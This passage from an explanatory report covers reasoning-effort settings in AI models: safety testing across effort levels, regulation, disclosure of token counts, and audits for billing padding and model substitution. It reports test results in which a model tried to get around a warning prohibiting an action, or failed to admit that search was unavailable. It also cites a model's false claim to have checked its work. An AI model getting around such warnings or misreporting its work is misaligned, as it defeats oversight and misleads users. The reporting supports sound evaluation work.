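Developers could reduce the cost of testing by covering only the default, lowest and highest levels. Most people are likely to use the default. Tests at the lowest level show how the model behaves when a business chooses that level to save money, and they should include reasoning turned off if the product allows that. Tests at the highest level show more of what the model can do. Based on the Artificial Analysis figures, testing low, medium and max would use about 1.5 times as many tokens as testing max alone, and 59% as many as testing all five levels.

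The developer would run its automated tests of refusals, prompt injection and honesty at all three effort levels, with the same prompts and safeguards. The tests would include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Experts testing for dangerous capabilities would concentrate on the highest level and run a few checks at the lower levels in case the model did better there.

If results at two of the three levels differed widely, the developer would also test the levels between them. Similarly, Conley and Chang suggest that staff review any model whose attack success rates on single prompts and in longer conversations differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models they tested exceeded that threshold.

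A 15-point rule would be too loose for effort settings. The gap between settings for Opus 4.8 was 13.7 points in the browser and 10.4 in coding, so neither would have triggered a review. Yet attacks succeeded 1.8 times as often at one setting as at the other in the browser, and 2.5 times as often in coding. A better rule would also use the ratio between the rates, as long as there were enough successful attacks to rule out chance.

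Testing three levels could miss a problem at a level in between, because models do not always improve or decline steadily with effort. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, got its best listed score on one version of FrontierCode at medium effort. A small sample of tests at each remaining level would reveal a large unexpected difference. If none of 100 independent attacks succeeded, the true success rate would probably be below 3%.

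The developer would need to repeat the tests whenever it changed the default or added a level. If Anthropic had had separate safety results for high and medium effort in March 2026, it could have checked them before lowering the default in Claude Code. Separate results for each product would also help, since a coding tool and an API may have different defaults.

OpenAI has already done something similar for time budgets. In September 2026, it launched dots, always-on agents that use GPT-6 Astra and have a time budget as well as an effort level. OpenAI tested the model with simulated budgets of four minutes, 30 minutes, four hours and a year. In one test, the model encountered a warning that prohibited an action, and failed if it tried to get around the warning.

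| Setting | Tried to get around a warning | Did not admit that search was unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Four minutes | 17.2% | 3.0% |
| 30 minutes | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| Four hours | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| One year | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Maximum reasoning, no time budget | 17.4% | 1.6% |

OpenAI concluded that the time budget did not meaningfully change how the model treated warnings. It also cautioned that the model may have done less work in the one-year runs, which could have lowered the rate. Readers can check both points against the published figures. A similar table for low, medium and max effort would answer many of the questions the honesty results leave open.

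### What the rules require

European and Californian rules require developers to test or report on serious risks, but they don't require separate results for each effort level. Anthropic says it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet both the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

The EU's Code, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing effort settings. Developers who sign it agree to use strong methods to find out what their most capable models can do. One method listed in the Code is adjusting test-time compute, the amount of computing a model does while working on a request. Developers are also expected to match the conditions in which they expect people to use the model, such as its access to tools. The inclusion of test-time compute favours tests at high effort, and the need to match expected use is a reason to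 include the default setting.

California's act, which the governor signed in September 2025, is less specific about testing. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks and what they found. The act does not mention inference settings, so a developer can choose the effort level for its tests. Because the act focuses on catastrophic risks, it also does not cover most everyday failures that could differ between settings, such as factual errors.

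Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires robustness and cybersecurity testing for AI systems in high-risk uses. According to Conley and Chang, those requirements take effect in December 2027 and do not specify whether testers should use single prompts or longer conversations. The researchers found that this choice could change which models looked safest.

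## How can a user tell how much effort was spent?

A user can usually see the effort setting they chose, but not how much reasoning the model did or whether it helped. A developer who uses the API may also get a count of reasoning tokens, but that count comes from the company that charges for them. Researchers have built outside checks, but most need the provider's help or a copy of the model. Someone who suspects a small decline in quality would need to run hundreds of tasks to confirm it.

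### What a product could disclose

A product could disclose the effort setting requested, the setting applied, the reasoning tokens used, and whether the extra reasoning changed the result. Suppose a developer requests max effort through an intermediary that changes the request to high. The model uses 2,600 reasoning tokens and gets the right answer, which it would also have reached at low effort. The developer could not tell from accurate reports of the two settings and the token count that low would have been enough.

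| Disclosure | Where it can appear | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requested | an effort menu or the developer's own records | whether any software changed it |
| Setting applied | a field in the API's response | how much the model reasoned |
| Reasoning tokens used | the usage record in the API's response | whether the count is honest and the reasoning useful |
| Effect on the result | repeated runs at two settings, with checked answers | whether one particular answer needed the effort |

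Effort menus, such as those in ChatGPT and Claude, show the requested setting. According to Hallie, Claude Code users can see reasoning as it streams before and between the agent's actions.

APIs can give developers more information, such as the count of reasoning tokens that OpenAI returns with each response. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which o4-mini solves a short problem about a ship. The user was billed for 2,950 output tokens, and 2,624 of them were hidden reasoning tokens, or about eight for every visible one.

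OpenAI's API also reports the applied value of a related setting, which controls whether the model can use its reasoning from earlier turns. A developer who relies on the model's default can see in the response which option was applied. A similar field for effort can reveal when intermediate software has changed the requested level.

Anthropic's API puts visible reasoning in "thinking blocks", and a turn on which Claude did not think has no block. According to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude always thinks at the extra-high and max effort levels. In a later version, whose example uses Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic warns that no level guarantees a thinking block on every request. Anthropic also warns that thinking tends to decrease as a conversation grows longer, so a user who stays on one level may get less reasoning per request as the conversation continues.

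According to *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 models returned summaries of their reasoning instead of the full text.

### Why labels, counts and summaries fall short

Software between the developer and the model can change the setting. The programming library described in Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort* sends Gemini the same level for high, extra-high and max. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, converts effort labels into token budgets for models that accept only budgets. Another service, described in Doubleword's *Reasoning effort*, rejects any level the model lacks, which is less convenient than substituting another level but shows the developer immediately that the requested one is unavailable.

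An accurate label can still mislead, because two models may do different amounts of work at "medium". A label for a whole conversation may also be wrong for some answers if the effort level changed partway through.

A token count measures how much text a model produced but is a poor guide to whether that text was useful. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used five methods to make four open models write longer visible answers. Each method increased the average length more than tenfold, while accuracy fell by 1.88 percentage points on average. The extra tokens were in visible output, but hidden reasoning could contain padding too.

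Users cannot tell what a reasoning summary leaves out. Vercel warns developers that requesting a summary does not establish the effort level or guarantee that any summary text will be returned. Missing reasoning text is also weak evidence that the model did not reason, because a business using OpenRouter can let the model reason but leave the reasoning out of the response.

The model's own claim to have checked its work is even weaker evidence, as GPT-5.6 Sol's false report on the DNA task showed. A log of the tests the software actually ran would be better evidence, if those tests covered what the user needed.

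### The reader of a forwarded answer

Many people read AI answers outside the product that produced them. A manager might receive a market analysis that a colleague copied from a chatbot into an email. The manager sees no effort menu or token count, and may not know that a model wrote the analysis.

The colleague could add a line giving the model, the date, the effort level and whether the model had searched the web. This would help the manager repeat the request, but the colleague could mistype the line or leave it out. A link to the provider's record would be harder to alter, though it might expose the rest of the conversation. The manager could probably judge the analysis better by looking at its sources and finding out whether a person had checked them.

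### Audits of hidden token counts

Even small errors in token counts can cost heavy users a lot. Wang and colleagues cite a single test of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. They estimate that misreporting the hidden tokens by 30% could have added more than $12,000 to the bill.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, proposed an audit that checks the count without revealing all the reasoning. It works as follows:

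1. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks and converts the tokens and blocks into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
2. It combines these into a cryptographic fingerprint and gives the fingerprint to an independent auditor. The provider cannot later change the reasoning without changing the fingerprint.
3. The auditor asks for a random sample and checks that it matches the fingerprint.
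4. Small neural networks judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

The fingerprint is meant to expose a false count, and the relevance check to expose padding. In tests on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated records when the padding was three times as long as the real reasoning. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, it detected the inflation 40.1% of the time.

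CoIn needs the provider's active cooperation, and it can wrongly flag an honest provider. The network that compares blocks with answers misclassified about 12% of genuine blocks, though an audit can use several blocks to reach its result. If an audit fails, the user can ask the provider to justify the charge by revealing the original reasoning.

Wang and colleagues developed PALACE, a model that estimates the number of hidden reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer. The provider must first supply examples of its models' reasoning to train PALACE, but it does not have to take part in each audit. In one test, 63.81% of the estimates were within 33% of the true count. For a response that used 3,000 reasoning tokens, that range is about 2,000 to 4,000, so PALACE could easily miss modest overcharging on a single request.

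Hoque and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider could defeat CoIn, PALACE and a third audit because the provider controls evidence that each audit relies on. In the worst case, it could inflate the hidden token count by 1,469% on average without being detected. A user who owed $100 for reasoning would then be charged about $1,569.

These experiments show what a dishonest provider could do, but they are not evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google overcharges anyone. An audit could still catch accidental billing errors, but passing it would not prove that a provider was honest.

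### Checking a seller without its help

Chen and colleagues designed a test for sellers that secretly lengthen visible answers. The tester asks each of 20 questions twice, once normally and once with an added prompt that encourages a longer answer. The added prompt should make an honest service's answers much longer, but it has less effect if the seller is already padding them.

The test needs no cooperation from the seller and no copy of the model, but it does not measure hidden reasoning. On open models, it raised false alarms less than 2% of the time on average, although the rate reached 7.3% for one model with a harmless system prompt.

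When the researchers tried the test on 15 third-party services that advertised OpenAI models, it flagged seven. Even with a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, it would be expected to flag only about one of 15 honest services. But all seven flagged services sold GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, and none of the four selling the older GPT-4o mini were flagged, so the newer models may simply respond less to a request for length. Six of the seven also had the lowest score that counts as an alarm. Running the same test on OpenAI's own API would help show whether the sellers or the models caused the alarms.

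Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the alarms do not prove deliberate padding. They also cite earlier audits of commercial gateways that found undisclosed model substitution and billing discrepancies of up to 62.8%, so buyers have reason to check intermediaries.

### Tests for a substituted model

A seller might also charge for one model and run a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that this is hard to detect because customers cannot inspect the model. A dishonest seller could also evade tests by recognising the test questions, or by mixing the real model's answers with the substitute's.

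*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service's responses with those of an authentic copy of the model that the tester runs. For each prompt, the tester ranks the service's response among responses from the copy. If the two models behave alike, the service's response should be equally likely to have any rank. Too many very high or very low ranks suggest a difference.

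The test works without the seller's help, and its queries look like ordinary requests. However, the tester must have the real model, so outsiders can't use the test on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. The test can also flag a harmless difference as substitution. Chen and colleagues found that it raised false alarms 5% of the time on services with no extra instructions. Adding a system prompt that told the model to be a helpful assistant increased that rate to 37% on average, and to 97% for one model.

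A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to avoid this problem. A harmless change, such as a new system prompt, tends to make all responses somewhat less typical of the advertised model. But if a seller substitutes another model for only some requests, a few responses look very unusual. In the company's tests, API-TAIL detected low rates of substitution while controlling false alarms across honest services.

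None of these tests is designed to show whether the right model ran at the requested effort level. With an open model, a tester could in principle run an authentic copy at that level and compare its responses with the seller's. A mismatch could come from another setting, so it would not prove that the seller had lowered the effort.

### Making reasoning charges verifiable

Sun, Kwon and colleagues want charges for reasoning to be verifiable. They also want providers to specify what each effort level controls, including the token budget, how long an agent runs and how it behaves.

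Specifying the levels would be the easier change. A provider could publish the typical range of tokens and tool calls at each level on a public set of tasks, though an exact token budget would conflict with adaptive thinking. Customers could then run those tasks, check whether their token and tool-call counts were in the range, and more easily spot any change in what "high" delivers.

Verifying charges is harder. Hoque and colleagues argue that the proof must come from something the provider does not control. They suggest secure hardware that certifies the computation, a cryptographic proof that it took place, or an independent party that runs the request again. Secure hardware that only counted tokens would not be enough for hidden reasoning, because the provider could submit text that the model never produced while answering. They did not build any of these systems, and they leave open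 how much the systems would slow down a large service.

### How many tasks a user's own test needs

Suppose a business believes that its model's success rate has fallen from 90% to 85%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, and accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of tasks it needs before the change, and again after it, is approximately:

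*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 = 682 tasks in each condition. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so the business should plan for about 690 in each condition, or 1,380 runs in total. At $1.24 a run, the average for GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort on one set of software repairs, the test would cost about $1,700.

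With 100 tasks in each condition, the business would have only about a 19% chance of detecting the fall. The 690 tasks must also be independent. Running 69 tasks ten times each would give less information, because a model tends to get the same result each time it repeats a task. The business also needs results from before the change, which it will have only if it was already keeping records.

A large decline is much easier to detect. About 60 tasks in each condition would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 70%. This may be why individual users can be right about a sudden collapse in quality but struggle to prove a gradual decline.

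Token counts can reveal some changes sooner. Suppose a model averages 2,000 reasoning tokens per task, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and the average then halves. If the spread stays the same, the number of tasks needed for the same 80% chance is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2,000² ÷ 1,000²

That comes to about 63 tasks in each condition, and nobody has to mark the answers. A business can collect the counts from its everyday work, along with the date, model, requested effort level and response time. But everyday work changes, as it did in benvanik's logs from Claude Code, so repeating a fixed set of tasks every week would give a fairer comparison.

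A fall in token use does not prove that quality has fallen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got better results than earlier models on several tests while using substantially fewer output tokens. Still, a sudden drop is a good reason to test quality, and customers would miss that warning if a provider did not disclose token counts.

### Should products show more?

Disclosure matters most when the effort level applied is not the one the user requested. If a business caps the level, or an intermediary replaces max with high, a user who knew could wait for a better answer or check the result more carefully. Showing the applied level would also have helped Claude Code users distinguish the effects of the lower default from the other faults in early 2026.

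Showing every user the effort details could clutter the interface, since most people asking for a recipe do not need a token count. A product could keep the details behind a button and show a notice only when the applied effort level differs from the requested one. Developers could get the full record through the API.

Providers also worry about competitors, because seeing a model's hidden reasoning can help a rival train a similar one. Hoque and colleagues add that revealing this reasoning could help attackers or expose private information. These are good reasons to withhold the full text, but an effort level and a token count reveal far less.

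An audit can still leak some of the reasoning. CoIn normally exposes fewer than 4% of the tokens and embeddings for up to 40% of the blocks. Sun, Wang and colleagues gave this kind of material to a language model and asked it to reconstruct the hidden text. On 100 mathematics samples, the reconstructed wording differed greatly from the original, but the researchers judged that the core meaning survived. The texts may have been similar partly because they were about the same problem.

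People may still treat "max" as a mark of quality, just as they trust longer explanations more. A plain description of the work would be safer than a label. For example, a product could say that the model ran at max effort, used 12,000 reasoning tokens, opened two sources and ran no tests. The user would then know that the model had worked for a long time without checking the result.
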